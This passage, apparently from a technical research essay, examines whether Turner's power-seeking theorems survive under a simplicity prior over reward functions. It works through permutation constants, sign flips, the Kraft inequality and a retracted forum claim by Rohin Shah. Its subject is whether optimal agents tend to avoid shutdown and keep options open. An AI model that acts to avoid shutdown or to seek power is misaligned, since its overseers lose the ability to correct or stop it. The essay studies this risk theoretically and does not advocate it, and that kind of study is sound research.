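| 100 | about $8\times10^{-31}$ | about $10^{-30}$ |

If the loss is 3 bits, someone who believes the simplicity prior can't dismiss option-preserving reward functions. At 100 bits, the theorem is still correct, but its guarantee is too weak to matter in practice.

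### Turner's theorem of 2021

Turner and colleagues expected an arbitrary reward function to favor power-seeking "in the absence of prior information". They added that even designers who try to specify a good reward function may struggle to find one that avoids the bad incentives.

In 2021, Turner considered simplicity as one kind of prior information. He wanted to rule out the hope that only contrived programs would compute power-seeking reward functions, which would make any reasonably simple way of choosing a reward function safe. He illustrated his argument with Minesweeper. Suppose we know that whenever a tile is safe, its mirror image across the board's diagonal hides a mine. A program that computes a safe tile's coordinates then needs only one more step, swapping the two coordinates, to compute a mined tile's, so a safe tile can't be much simpler than every mined one.

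His theorem applies the same idea to reward functions. It assumes an environment that meets the conditions of Proposition 6.9 or Theorem 6.13. PS is the set of computable reward functions that make the power-seeking action strictly optimal, and NPS the set of those that choose a fixed non-power-seeking action. If $P$ is the simplicity prior on some universal machine, then

$$P(\text{PS}) \ge 2^{-(K(\phi)+O(1))}\, P(\text{NPS}).$$

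The proof sketch has four steps.

1. A program can find a suitable $\phi$ by going through all permutations of the states and checking each against the theorem's conditions, so $K(\phi)$ is relatively small.
2. By the orbit theorems, $\phi$ turns every member of NPS into a member of PS.
3. Computing the rearranged reward function takes at most $K(\phi)+O(1)$ more bits than computing the original, so its prior probability falls by at most the corresponding factor.
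4. Adding up over NPS gives the result.

Steps 2 to 4 apply the weighted lemma with $q = 2^{-(K(\phi)+O(1))}$, and they are sound. Turner did not claim that PS must have at least as much probability as NPS. Some reference machines may give particular NPS functions very short descriptions. The proof also uses a single permutation and assumes nothing about how many more options the power-seeking action offers.

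One reader's proposed use of the theorem shows why the size of the constant matters. Suppose the simplest reward function is at least 20 bits shorter than the simplest one that captures what humans want. If permuting it adds 15 bits, then some power-seeking reward function is at least 5 bits shorter than the one that captures what humans want, and so at least 32 times as probable. Turner objected that the simplest reward function is probably constant, so permuting it changes nothing. The reader then proposed starting from the simplest reward function that doesn't make everything optimal. Even with that change, the argument works only if the permutation adds fewer bits than the gap between the two starting functions. If permuting adds 100 bits and the gap is 20, the theorem doesn't show that any power-seeking reward function is shorter than the one that captures what humans want.

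Turner also asked what would follow if the bound were nearly exact. Suppose that NPS had 1,000 times the probability of PS under the simplicity prior. Permuting the prior gives each reward function the probability that the original prior gives its rearranged version. PS then has at least the probability that NPS had, and NPS has at most the probability that PS had, so PS is at least 1,000 times as probable as NPS under the permuted prior. If $\phi$ has a short description, the two priors also imply nearly the same simplicity for each reward function, since no reward function's weight changes by more than a factor of $2^{K(\phi)+O(1)}$. A strong preference for closing options would then depend on how the states happened to be labeled.

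### The description of the environment

Turner first claimed that the constant in his bound didn't depend on the environment, because one search program works for all environments. He later corrected this. The search program has to test permutations against a particular environment, and the original proof sketch gave it a description of that environment as input without counting the description's length. But $K(\phi)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $\phi$ without any input. If the length of inputs didn't count, every string would have a description length close to zero, because a very short program can copy its input to its output.

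For an environment $M$, the search therefore proves only that

$$K(\phi) \le K(M) + K(\text{search}) + O(1).$$

Some large environments have short descriptions. The toy environment has over a million states, but a few rules generate all its transitions, and the label of the shutdown state may be the only detail without a pattern. Even a small environment needs a long description if its transitions have no pattern. With 1,024 states and two actions in each state, the description has to list 2,048 destinations at 10 bits each, or 20,480 bits in total, and the guaranteed share falls to about $10^{-6165}$.

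The search is only one way to describe a permutation, and $K(\phi)$ is the length of the shortest description. If the agent maximizes average reward and the closing action leads to a single terminal state, the permutation only has to swap that state with some other reachable terminal state. The program can then include the two labels directly, at about 18 bits each in an environment of 1,024 states, regardless of the other transitions. Its length grows by only about one bit per label each time the number of states doubles. At discount rates below 1, a permutation may have to match whole branches, state by state. For two branches of 100 states with patternless labels, the list of pairs alone takes well over 1,000 bits.

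In the discussion of Turner's results, a critic argued that the supposedly small constant was unbounded. Representing even a very simple environment and checking permutations would take far more than 100 bits, the critic said, so the reward functions constructed in the proof would have less than $2^{-100}$ times the probability of the originals. In an edit, the critic conceded that the constructed reward functions may be more probable than that, but said the proof sketch does not show it. Another participant withdrew his defense of a small constant but still thought similar results were likely to hold in practice.

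Turner's answer was that the bound is very loose. The proof counts only those power-seeking reward functions that come from permuting a non-power-seeking one, and it weights each as if its shortest program were the original function's program plus the permutation. In the toy environment, for example, the shutdown state might have the patternless label 733,412 and be swapped with ending 1. Describing this permutation takes over 30 bits, so the lemma allows for a loss of that size. But the swap increases the weight, because the reward function that rewards ending 1 has a much shorter program than the one that rewards ending 733,412.

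Because the bound is loose, it gives no reason to believe that the true share is near $10^{-30}$, but its looseness isn't evidence that the share is large. If the shutdown state has the convenient label instead, the same swap loses weight. Turner expected that adding the contributions of many different permutations would give a higher total, but that sum requires a separate calculation.

He also pointed to utility functions over histories of actions and observations. For every action, a short program can return 1 if the agent takes that action at a given time after a given history and 0 otherwise, so every action is optimal for some simple utility function. However, as in the pixel environment, utility functions of this kind don't tend to favour survival even when all of them are weighted equally. The example doesn't restore the lost constant for rewards over states.

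### Treating the environment as given

One repair is to state explicitly the assumption behind the original proof. The details here are derived from the lemma and are not a published theorem. The conditional description length $K(R \mid M)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $R$ given a complete description of $M$. The conditional simplicity prior gives $R$ a weight proportional to $2^{-K(R \mid M)}$.

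Suppose the description of $M$ also marks the state and the two actions that the theorem compares. A search program can then read it, go through all permutations in a fixed order and stop at the first involution that meets the theorem's conditions. If the transition probabilities are fractions, each check is a finite calculation. For the toy environment the number of permutations has nearly six million digits, but description length ignores running time. The text of the program is the same for every environment, so

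$$K(\phi\cdot R \mid M) \le K(R \mid M) + c,$$

where $c$ depends only on the reference machine. Turner's original claim of a constant that does not depend on the environment is correct for this prior.

The constant may still be large. The search program has to compute the available options, discard the dominated ones, apply a permutation and compare the results, which could take hundreds of bits on a bare universal machine. With average reward and a marked shutdown state, a much shorter program is enough. It swaps shutdown with the first other terminal state that the agent can reach, so it does not need to search through permutations.

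Conditioning on the environment also changes which reward functions are simple, and the change can favor shutdown. Without the description of $M$, a program for the toy reward function that rewards shutdown has to contain the shutdown state's label, which takes about 30 bits if the label is 733,412. With the description available, the program can refer to "the terminal state one step from the start" instead. The endings behind the hub all occupy the same position in the environment, so a program that singles out one of them still has to use its label. The repaired theorem guarantees option-preserving reward functions a minimum share that doesn't shrink as environments get larger, but their share in the toy environment may be lower under the conditional prior than under the unconditional one.

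The two description lengths can't differ by more than the environment's own description. A program that needs no input still works when one is available, and a program that needs $M$ can include it, so

$$K(R \mid M) - O(1) \le K(R) \le K(R \mid M) + K(M) + O(1).$$

The choice between the conditional and unconditional versions matters little when a few rules generate the environment, but it can make a difference of thousands of bits when the environment has no pattern. The conditional version is more natural for a programmer writing a reward function for an existing simulator, because the new code can refer to the environment already in the simulator.

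### Changing the sign of the reward

Another repair replaces the permutation $\phi$ with a different kind of map. The proof of the lemma needs only a one-to-one map that turns reward functions favoring closing into ones favoring keeping options open, without reducing their weight too much. If closing leads to exactly one outcome, multiplying all rewards by $-1$ is such a map.

Take the robot that can go left to shutdown or right to the hub. If left is strictly better under $R$, then

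$$R(S) > (1-\gamma)R(H) + \gamma\max\{R(A), R(B)\}.$$

After the change of sign, going left is worth $-R(S)$. Going right and settling in $A$ is worth $-(1-\gamma)R(H) - \gamma R(A)$. By the inequality, this is more than $-R(S)$, so going right is strictly better. The change of sign therefore makes shutdown strictly the worst outcome if it was strictly the best before.

The program for $-R$ runs the program for $R$ and changes the sign of the result. The extra instructions don't refer to any state, so their length $c_{\text{neg}}$ is the same for an environment with three endings and one with a million. It follows that

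$$W_{\text{keep}} \ge 2^{-c_{\text{neg}}}\, W_{\text{close}}.$$

If changing the sign of a reward function takes 3 bits on the reference machine, reward functions that favor keeping options open have at least 1/9 of the combined weight of the two sides. If it takes 10 bits, they have at least about 1/1,000.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) provides a precedent for the claim that reversing a reward function's sign adds little complexity. It examines whether simplicity can reveal what a person wants from what the person does. It models a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior. Proposition 8 shows that if a pair fits the person's behavior, so does the pair with both signs reversed, and that the two pairs have comparable complexity. The paper concludes that complexity can't distinguish a reasonable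 human reward function from its negative. The planner in that paper changes along with the reward, so behavior stays the same, whereas the agent in the shutdown argument still maximizes, so its behavior changes. Both arguments need the sign change to add little complexity. Applying this to the weighted lemma is again a derivation that doesn't appear in the paper.

Whether an operation such as negation has a short program depends on the machine, so the proposition needs complexity to be measured in a language that is reasonable for such operations. For example, *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior* constructs universal machines that reserve their shortest programs for one chosen function and make every other program longer by any chosen number of bits. If the chosen function rewards shutdown, its negative needs a long program on that machine, as does almost every other function.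 The inequality still holds, but $c_{\text{neg}}$ is so large that it guarantees nothing useful.

The sign change also requires no symmetry in the environment, so the calculation for the robot uses no extra corridor, even at discount rates below 1. The argument works with random transitions too, because negating every reward negates every expected reward.

The earlier example with two lotteries shows the effect. Shutdown leads to $S$, while staying on offers a choice between an even lottery over $A$ and $B$ and an even lottery over $C$ and $D$. When the rewards 10, 9, 6, 0 and 0 were assigned to these five outcomes, shutdown was strictly better in 32 of the 60 arrangements. Changing the signs of the rewards gives the following possibilities.

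- If $S$ pays $-10$ or $-9$, staying on is always better, since at least one lottery is worth $-5$ or more. This covers 24 arrangements.
- If $S$ pays $-6$, staying on is better in all 12 arrangements, because the better lottery is worth at least $-4.5$.
- If $S$ pays 0, shutdown is better in all 24 arrangements, because each lottery includes at least one ending with a negative reward.

Staying on is therefore better in 36 of the 60 arrangements with changed signs. Across all 120 reward functions, staying on is better in 64 and shutdown is better in 56. The orbit theorem guarantees nothing here, but pairing each reward function with its negative guarantees that staying on is better with probability at least one half when the two have equal weight.

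However, the guarantee is weaker than it may look. If a reward function is 1 in shutdown and 0 elsewhere, an agent with the negated function gets −1 for shutting down and is indifferent among all the other endings. It avoids shutdown, but gains nothing from the large choice of endings behind the hub. The argument also doesn't depend on the number of those endings. If the hub led to only one ending, the same inequality would hold, and so would its reverse. Extra endings matter because they break this symmetry. For example, with rewards of 2 in $S$, 5 in $A$ and 0 in $B$, an average-reward agent goes right to reach $A$. If the signs are flipped, it still goes right, but to reach $B$.

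The set of possible reward functions must also contain the negative of each function in it. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, $1-R$ can replace $-R$ with a similar increase in complexity. The toy reward functions, which assign 1 to one ending and 0 elsewhere, do not include their own negatives, so the argument does not apply to them.

### Closing actions with several outcomes

If the agent can still choose between two or more outcomes after closing, changing the sign of the rewards can fail to reverse its preference for closing. Suppose the closing action leads to two endings with rewards 5 and 0, while the option-preserving action leads to three endings with rewards 4, 3 and 1. Closing is better because of the 5. Changing the sign gives $-5$ and 0 for closing, and $-4$, $-3$ and $-1$ for the other action, so closing is still better because of the 0. This happens whenever both the best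 and the worst ending are on the closing side.

Such cases are rare under IID rewards from a continuous distribution if closing leaves few endings. Let closing lead to $k$ endings and the other action to $m$. Among the reward functions whose best ending is on the closing side, the worst ending is also there in a fraction

$$\frac{k-1}{k+m-1}$$

of cases. With $k=1$ this is 0, and with $k=2$ and $m=3$ it is 1/4. If closing leads to two of the toy environment's 1,048,575 endings, it is about one in a million.

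Under a simplicity prior, however, a rare case can have a lot of weight. Suppose the closing action leads to the endings with the lowest and highest labels, 1 and 1,048,575, and a reward function gives each ending a reward equal to its label. The program that computes this function only has to return its input, so it is among the shortest possible. The best ending has the highest label and the worst has the lowest. Negating the function swaps the two, so both the function and its negative favor closing.

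No other transformation of the reward values can fill the gap. Suppose closing leads to endings with rewards 5 and 2, and every ending on the other side pays 2. Replace each reward $x$ by $g(x)$, where $g$ is any function. Closing then offers the larger of $g(5)$ and $g(2)$, while the other action offers $g(2)$, so closing is always at least as good. Only a map that treats states differently can make the option-preserving action strictly better, and such a map must contain information about which states lie on which side.

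That makes the guarantee depend again on how many bits it takes to describe a permutation. For example, suppose the toy environment is extended so that the agent can leave one of two final messages before it switches off, and the model counts these as two endings. If both endings have patternless labels, naming them takes about 60 bits. The lemma then guarantees option-preserving reward functions a share of only about $10^{-18}$, even if the permutation swaps these endings with two that have very short labels. If the shutdown state doesn't record the message, there is a single ending, and the guarantee from changing the sign applies in full.

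## What extra options add under a simplicity prior

The guarantees for the simplicity prior so far use a single map, either one permutation or a change of sign, and do not depend on how many endings lie behind the hub. When all rearrangements count equally, that number matters, because $n$ copies of the closing option raise the guaranteed share from 1/2 to $n/(n+1)$. Having many permutations also helps under a simplicity prior, as Turner expected, but only by a constant factor, because a program has to specify which permutation it applies.

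### Adding up many permutations

Suppose there are $n$ involutions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$, each of which turns every reward function that strictly favors closing into one that strictly favors keeping options open. Turner and Tadepalli also require that no two results coincide, even if they come from different starting functions. Each result then adds its own weight to $W_{\text{keep}}$, so we can apply the weighted lemma once for each permutation and add the inequalities:

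$$W_{\text{keep}} \ge (q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n)\, W_{\text{close}}.$$

Here every reward function that favors closing keeps at least a fraction $q_k$ of its weight under $\phi_k$. If all weights are equal, every $q_k$ is 1, the sum is $n$, and the guaranteed share is the familiar $n/(n+1)$.

Under the simplicity prior, a program can apply $\phi_k$ by going through the suitable permutations in a fixed order and stopping at the $k$-th. This takes $K(k)$ bits to specify $k$, plus a fixed number $c$ of bits for the search program, the description of the environment and the joining instructions. The lemma therefore holds with $q_k = 2^{-(c+K(k))}$, which gives

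$$W_{\text{keep}} \ge 2^{-c} \left( \sum_{k=1}^{n} 2^{-K(k)} \right) W_{\text{close}}.$$

The shortest programs for the numbers 1 to $n$ form a prefix code, so by the Kraft inequality the sum in brackets is at most 1, however large $n$ is. If $c$ is 3 bits, for example, the guaranteed share can't exceed 1/9, no matter how many copies there are.

An explicit code shows how quickly the sum approaches its limit. The Elias gamma code writes a number in binary and puts one zero in front for every digit after the first. The code words for 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 010, 011 and 00100, and the number $i$ takes $2\lfloor\log_2 i\rfloor + 1$ bits. With these lengths in place of $K(k)$ and $c$ still equal to 3, one copy guarantees a share of 1/17, or 5.9 percent. Three copies guarantee 8.6 percent and seven guarantee 9.9 percent. A million copies guarantee just under 1/9, or 11.1 percent, which is less than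 twice the guarantee from one.

A better code for $k$ doesn't remove the limit. If the program is given $n$, it can specify any $k$ in about $\log_2 n$ bits, but each factor is then about $1/n$, so the $n$ factors add up to about 1. Finding the permutations in some other way doesn't help either, because the shortest programs for the permutations also form a prefix code.

### Rohin Shah's claim and its retraction

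Much of this argument came up in a forum discussion of the theorems. A reader asked whether the results would still hold under a Kolmogorov prior, another name for the simplicity prior. Rohin Shah, a co-author of Turner and colleagues' paper, replied that the numbers would change but the conclusion would probably be similar. He thought one could prove that for every reward function that doesn't seek power, there are $N$ that do, each more complex by at most a small constant. He reasoned that one can construct each of them by permuting the original, and he took the permutation to have constant complexity.

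If this were true, the number of options would matter almost as much as it does in the unweighted count. If a million variants each took 10 extra bits to specify, power-seeking reward functions would have about 1,000 times the weight of the others.

A critic objected that if specifying the permutation takes $b$ bits, each variant's prior weight falls by a factor of $2^b$. For the $N$ variants to outweigh the original, $b$ would have to be smaller than $\log_2 N$, which is too few bits to distinguish $N$ permutations. The "small constant" can't account for these extra bits, because their number grows with $N$.

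Some permutations can have descriptions shorter than $\log_2 N$ bits, but only if others have longer ones. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) points out that Shannon's lower bound applies to $K$ because $K$ is the length of a prefix code, so the average description length for a million permutations is at least about 20 bits. Descriptions much shorter than this are rare. By a counting theorem in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), at least 15/16 of any million objects need 15 bits or more. This remains true even if the program receives other information that doesn't count toward its length, such as a full description of the environment.

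Shah accepted the objection and revised his claim. Each variant would require a small constant number of extra bits plus a term of order $\log N$, which he said accounts for the number of times the program has to apply the permutation. He concluded that the argument would show power-seeking to be at best slightly less probable than its opposite, though he didn't expect the bound to be tight. If the second term is exactly $\log_2 N$, this agrees with the sum above, because $N$ variants with a factor of $2^{-c}/N$ each contribute $2^{-c}$ in total. But the coefficient of the logarithm matters. If the second term were $2\log_2 N$, the total would be only $2^{-c}/N$, and more copies would weaken the guarantee.

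The critic then pointed out that these permutations are involutions, so applying one twice restores the original reward function. Shah agreed and replaced repeated application with a search for the $k$-th suitable permutation. The critic also pointed out that describing the environment adds complexity, and Shah then retracted his original claim. He kept the paragraph but marked it as wrong, and added that he still expected similar results in practice, although the argument was weaker than he had thought and the effect was probably weaker too.

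### The toy environment with shutdown at label 1

So far, the Kraft inequality only limits what one method of proof can guarantee. In the toy environment, the actual share can be limited too. The programs for the toy reward functions $R_j$ differ only in the label $j$ of the rewarded ending, so their relative weights depend only on the labels.

Let the Elias gamma code describe the labels, and give the shutdown state label 1. Its code word has one bit, so shutdown has a weight of 1/2. Labels 2 and 3 take three bits each and together weigh $2 \times 1/8 = 1/4$. Labels 4 to 7 take five bits each and together weigh $4 \times 1/32 = 1/8$. Each further binary digit doubles the number of labels but makes each code word two bits longer, so every group weighs half as much as the one before. For labels with up to 20 digits, the endings behind the hub have a total weight of

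$$\frac14 + \frac18 + \dots + \frac{1}{2^{20}} = \frac12 - \frac{1}{2^{20}}.$$

After rescaling, shutdown is optimal with probability 524,288/1,048,575, slightly over one half. With equal weights, it was 1/1,048,575. The table shows how the hub's share changes as the environment grows.

| Terminal states | Hub's share with equal weights | Hub's share with Elias gamma weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
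| 7 | 85.7% | 42.9% |
| 1,023 | 99.90% | 49.95% |
| 1,048,575 | 99.9999% | 49.99995% |

With equal weights, every new ending lowers the probability of all the others, including shutdown. The gamma code instead reserves half of the code space for numbers above 1 from the start, and new endings only use up more of this half.

The figure of one half depends on this code and on shutdown having the shortest label. If the first bit of a description instead indicates whether a gamma code word or a plain 20-digit label follows, shutdown has a share of about 1/4 and the hub about 3/4. Whenever a prefix code gives label 1 a code word of $l$ bits, all other labels together have a weight of at most $1 - 2^{-l}$, so adding endings can't push shutdown's share below $2^{-l}$ as long as that code word stays the same.

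In this example, the permutation argument's lower bound on the hub's weight is too low only by a factor of about $2^c$, which doesn't grow with the number of endings. Swapping label 1 with each of the others in turn produces all the toy reward functions that favor the hub. Their combined weight is almost exactly the weight of the one that favors shutdown, while the argument guarantees nearly $2^{-c}$ times that weight. No argument based only on the number of copies could guarantee the hub more than half of the weight here. A full simplicity prior also includes reward functions outside the toy set, such as those that penalize shutdown, and these can change the result.

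### Turner's appeal to the number of permutations

Turner expected a larger share because there are so many permutations. An environment with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states has $|\mathcal{S}|!$ of them, and for any reward function that doesn't seek power, at least half produce a variant that makes power-seeking at least weakly optimal. If a significant fraction of these variants strictly favor power-seeking, they add an enormous number of terms to the total. Turner thought it implausible that all of these permutations were complex, so he expected some of the terms to be fairly large. When he later corrected his theorem, he mentioned this argument as a possible way to strengthen the bound but left the question open.

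The number of terms doesn't have the effect Turner hoped for. Counting the start state and the hub, the toy environment has 1,048,577 states and about $2^{19{,}500{,}000}$ permutations. A typical permutation therefore takes about 19.5 million bits to describe, so the factor $2^{-K(\phi)}$ in its term is roughly the reciprocal of the number of terms. By the Kraft inequality, these factors add up to at most 1 over all permutations.

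"At least half" also doesn't imply that any of these permutations are simple. At most $2^{1000}$ permutations have descriptions of 1,000 bits or fewer, a negligible fraction of $2^{19{,}500{,}000}$, so a set could contain 99.9999 percent of all permutations and none of those with such short descriptions.

Using all permutations at once also counts some reward functions repeatedly. In the small case with rewards of 5, 2 and 0 in the endings $S$, $A$ and $B$, two arrangements favor shutdown, and four of the six permutations move the 5 out of $S$. Applying those four permutations to both arrangements gives eight results, but only four arrangements favor the hub, so each appears twice. With 1,048,575 endings and different rewards in all of them, each would appear $1{,}048{,}574!$ times. Turner and Tadepalli's requirement that results never coincide rules out this repetition. Without it, adding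 the terms would give a total far larger than the reward functions' actual weight.

Turner was still right that some suitable permutations can be simple, but showing this requires finding them. In the toy environment with shutdown at label 1, a short program can move every reward up by one label and the last reward to label 1, which turns the reward function for shutdown into the one for label 2. Reversing the order of the labels is just as easy to program and turns the reward function for shutdown into the one for label 1,048,575. These examples support a guarantee of the size already derived, with a constant that depends on how short the programs are.

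### Where the true share can differ from the guarantee

Turner also calls his bound loose because power-seeking reward functions can have short programs of their own, and this reason is sounder. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* shows that a reversible operation can change an object's description length in either direction by at most roughly the length of a program for the operation. If a swap takes 30 bits, the rearranged reward function can therefore have anywhere from about a billionth to about a billion times the original's weight. The Kraft inequality limits the sum of the lowest possible values, but $W_{\text{keep}}$ can still be far larger than $W_{\text{close}}$. If shutdown has a long label and many other endings have short ones, the hub can have nearly all the weight in the toy environment while the guarantee stays below one half.

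The true share still has a lower bound, which also applies under the full prior. Suppose a program of $l$ bits computes a reward function that strictly favors closing, and the program doesn't become longer as the environment gains endings. Then reward functions that favor closing always have a probability of at least $2^{-l}$, so their share can't shrink towards zero as $1/(n+1)$ does.

In the pixel environment from earlier, at most about one in $10^{196}$ rearrangements of any utility function strictly favors dying. But a short program can return 1 if the first pixel flips at the first step and the image never changes afterwards, and 0 otherwise. If this program takes 100 bits, utility functions that strictly favor dying have a probability of at least about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, which is far more than $10^{-196}$. Surviving could still be optimal with a probability very close to 1. In the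 toy environment, a minimum of $8 \times 10^{-31}$ would be far below the one in a million that shutdown gets with equal weights. Such a minimum therefore matters in practice only if some reward function that favors shutdown has a very short program.

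## How much weight the shortest reward programs carry

Under a simplicity prior, long programs are so numerous that together they hold far more weight than their individual weights suggest. The prior therefore can't be reduced to a handful of short programs, even though each short program, such as one that rewards shutdown, keeps its weight however many endings the environment gains.

### A minimum that does not shrink

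Let $k$ be the description length of the reward function that is 1 in the shutdown state and 0 everywhere else. The share favoring shutdown is then at least $2^{-k}$. Chaitin (1975) notes in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* that this function's weight is also at least $2^{-k}$ if the prior counts all programs that compute it, since the shortest is one of them.

When the toy reward functions are weighted equally, shutdown's share is $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of endings. This equal-weight share falls below the bound of $2^{-k}$ once $M$ exceeds $2^k$. If $k$ is 20, the bound is 1/1,048,576, almost exactly the equal-weight share in the toy environment. With a billion endings, the equal-weight share is one in a billion, while the bound is still about one in a million.

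The argument requires $k$ to stay the same as the environment grows. This holds if shutdown keeps its label and new endings get higher ones. It also holds under the conditional prior, where a program can refer to "the terminal state one step from the start". But if shutdown always has the highest label, the program has to contain $M$. For a patternless number near one million, this takes about 30 bits, so the bound is about one in a billion. Chaitin proves that $K(M)$ exceeds $\log_2 M$ for infinitely many $M$, so in this case the bound falls below $1/M$ infinitely often.

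By the same reasoning, a short program that rewards a fixed ending behind the hub keeps its weight, so shutdown's share can't approach 1 either.

### The weight of long programs

Fewer than $2^n$ objects have a description shorter than $n$ bits, so fewer than 1,024 reward functions have one shorter than 10 bits. A function with a 9-bit description has a weight of 1/512, and one with a 1,000-bit description has a weight of about $10^{-301}$. If only individual weights mattered, one could ignore every function whose description is longer than a few dozen bits.

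However, the number of objects grows almost as fast as their weights shrink. It would double with each added bit if programs didn't have to use some of their bits to mark where they end.

Chaitin works out the cost for strings of $n$ bits. A program can specify any such string by giving $n$ and then listing the bits, which takes $n + K(n)$ bits and a constant. Up to a constant factor, at most a fraction $2^{-j}$ of the strings have descriptions more than $j$ bits shorter than this. A typical string therefore has a weight of about $2^{-(n+K(n))}$, and all $2^n$ strings together have a weight of about

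$$2^n \cdot 2^{-(n+K(n))} = 2^{-K(n)}.$$

Grouping objects by complexity gives the same total. About $2^{n-K(n)}$ objects have complexity at most $n$, so those with complexity close to $n$ have a combined weight of about $2^{-K(n)}$. Since bit strings can encode reward tables, the estimate also applies to reward tables of all sizes.

$K(n)$ is the description length of a single number, so it grows very slowly. The standard code described earlier uses about 18 bits for $n = 1{,}000$. Up to a constant factor, the objects with complexity near 1,000 bits therefore have a combined weight of at least $2^{-18}$, or about 4 in a million, although each weighs about $10^{-301}$.

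The same code gives a lower bound on the weight of everything more complex than $n$ bits. For some constant $c$ that depends on the reference machine,

$$\sum_{m>n} 2^{-K(m)} \;\ge\; c \sum_{m>n} \frac{1}{m(\log_2 m)^2} \;\approx\; \frac{0.69\,c}{\log_2 n}.$$

This bound halves between a thousand bits and a million, and halves again between a million and a trillion. A better code would give an even slower decline. Chaitin proves that if a program can compute $f(n)$ and the sum of $2^{-f(n)}$ converges, then $K(n)$ is at most $f(n)$ plus a constant. So for every such $f$, $2^{-K(n)}$ is at least $2^{-f(n)}$ up to a constant factor.

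Because of this heavy tail, the average complexity of an object drawn from the prior is infinite. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proves this by contradiction. Suppose that the sum of $K(x)\,2^{-K(x)}$ over all objects is at most some number $d$. Dividing each term by $d$ gives weights that sum to at most 1, and a program can approximate them from below. The simplicity prior must then match these weights up to some constant factor $a$, so

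$$\frac{K(x)\,2^{-K(x)}}{d} \le a\, 2^{-K(x)}$$

for every $x$. But this means that $K(x)$ never exceeds $ad$, which is impossible because there are infinitely many objects and only finitely many short programs. Tadaki's proof works for slowly growing functions of $K$ too, so even the average of $\log_2 K(x)$ is infinite.

Excluding programs that run for a very long time doesn't remove the tail. *Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information* (2009) proves that when the prior counts only programs within a time limit, its entropy, the average number of bits its weights imply, is still infinite.

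### Two codes for the labels

The average can be infinite even when one short program carries a great deal of weight. Two codes for the toy environment's labels illustrate this. The Elias gamma code, which gave shutdown a share of one half when shutdown had label 1, uses nearly two bits for each binary digit of the label. The Elias delta code writes the number of digits in gamma code, then the digits themselves, omitting the first because it is always 1. Its code words for 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 0100, 0101 and 01100.

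Delta code is longer than gamma code for a few small numbers but much shorter for large ones. The label 733,412 has 20 binary digits and takes 39 bits in gamma code but 28 in delta code, so its weight is 2,048 times as large under delta code. The table shows how much weight each code gives to the first labels when labels can be arbitrarily large.

| Labels | Gamma code | Delta code |
|---|---|---|
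| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 to 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 1 to 7 | 87.5% | 75% |
| 1 to 1,023 | 99.90% | 89.8% |
| 1 to 1,048,575 | 99.9999% | 94.7% |

Under gamma, the labels with $d$ digits have a total weight of $2^{-d}$, and the average code word has 3 bits. Under delta, their total weight is $2^{-\ell(d)}$, where $\ell(d)$ is the length of the gamma code word for $d$. This has the same form as $2^{-K(n)}$, with the length of an explicit code word in place of $K$. Labels with more than 1,023 digits have a total weight of about $10^{-308}$ under gamma but 1/1,024 under delta. The average delta code word is infinitely long because each doubling of the number of digits adds about three quarters of a bit to the average.

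In the toy environment with shutdown at label 1, the delta weights sum to 94.7 percent, so rescaling gives shutdown a share of 52.8 percent, slightly more than under gamma. Adding more endings lowers this share, but never below 50 percent. The heavy tail helps the hub very little here because label 1 already has half of the code space. If shutdown has the label 733,412 instead, its share is about 4 in a billion, far below the uniform share of one in a million.

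Neither code says how much weight the shortest programs have on an actual reference machine, which depends on the choice of machine.

### Finitely many states and reward values

A finite environment whose rewards have finite precision has only finitely many reward functions, so their average complexity is finite. Suppose each of the toy environment's 1,048,575 endings has a whole-number reward from 0 to 255, which takes 8 bits to store. A complete table of rewards then has $n = 8{,}388{,}600$ bits, so there are $2^n$ such tables.

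Nearly all reward tables lack a short description, by the same counting argument that Shen (2015) gives for strings in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*. If all tables have equal weight, their average complexity is at least the entropy of the distribution, which is $n$ bits, by Shannon's lower bound. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* adds that, for any computable distribution, the average complexity exceeds the entropy by at most the description length of the distribution plus a constant.

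The simplicity prior gives these patternless tables a combined weight of about $2^{-K(n)}$. If specifying $n$ takes 20 bits, that weight is about one in a million, but the tables still add about 8 bits to the average complexity because each one is so long.

The patternless tables matter for the agent's choice because nearly all of them favor the hub. If all tables have equal weight, shutdown is strictly optimal only when it has a higher reward than each of the million other endings. The probability of this is about $10^{-1785}$, far less than $1/M$, because there are only 256 possible values and thousands of endings almost always have the maximum reward of 255. For the same reason, the probability that shutdown is weakly optimal is about 1/256, and adding more endings would not change this.

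Let $f$ be the uniform distribution over all tables. By a theorem that Grünwald and Vitányi state for all such distributions, the simplicity prior gives every table at least as much weight as $f$ does, up to a constant factor. The prior is therefore a mixture of a uniform part, with weight $2^{-(K(f)+O(1))}$, and a remainder. A program that describes $f$ needs only the number of endings and the precision of the rewards. Under the conditional prior, specifying the number of endings adds almost nothing to the program's length, so for a fixed precision the uniform part keeps a fixed share of the prior as the environment grows.

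The hub therefore has its own minimum share, which requires neither a permutation nor a change of sign, but this minimum may be small. If $f$ takes 40 bits to describe, the uniform part has a weight of about $10^{-12}$, and we learn little from this about the remaining weight.

These minimum shares still hold when the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Tadaki notes that the weights $2^{-K(x)}$ always sum to less than 1, so dividing by the sum increases each one. Restricting the prior to one environment's reward functions raises the shares further. If those functions have 1/16 of the total weight, one with a $k$-bit description has a share of at least $2^{4-k}$. Neither step changes the ratio between two functions' weights.

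### Steeper and shallower weights

Replacing the weight $2^{-K(R)}$ with $2^{-bK(R)}$ for some $b$ above 1 strengthens the preference for simplicity, because each bit removed from the description then multiplies the weight by $2^b$ instead of 2. For the three reward functions with descriptions of 10, 12 and 15 bits, the simplicity prior gave shares of about 78, 20 and 2 percent. With $b = 2$ they become 94, 6 and 0.1 percent, and with $b = 1/2$, which weakens the preference, they become 60, 30 and 11 percent.

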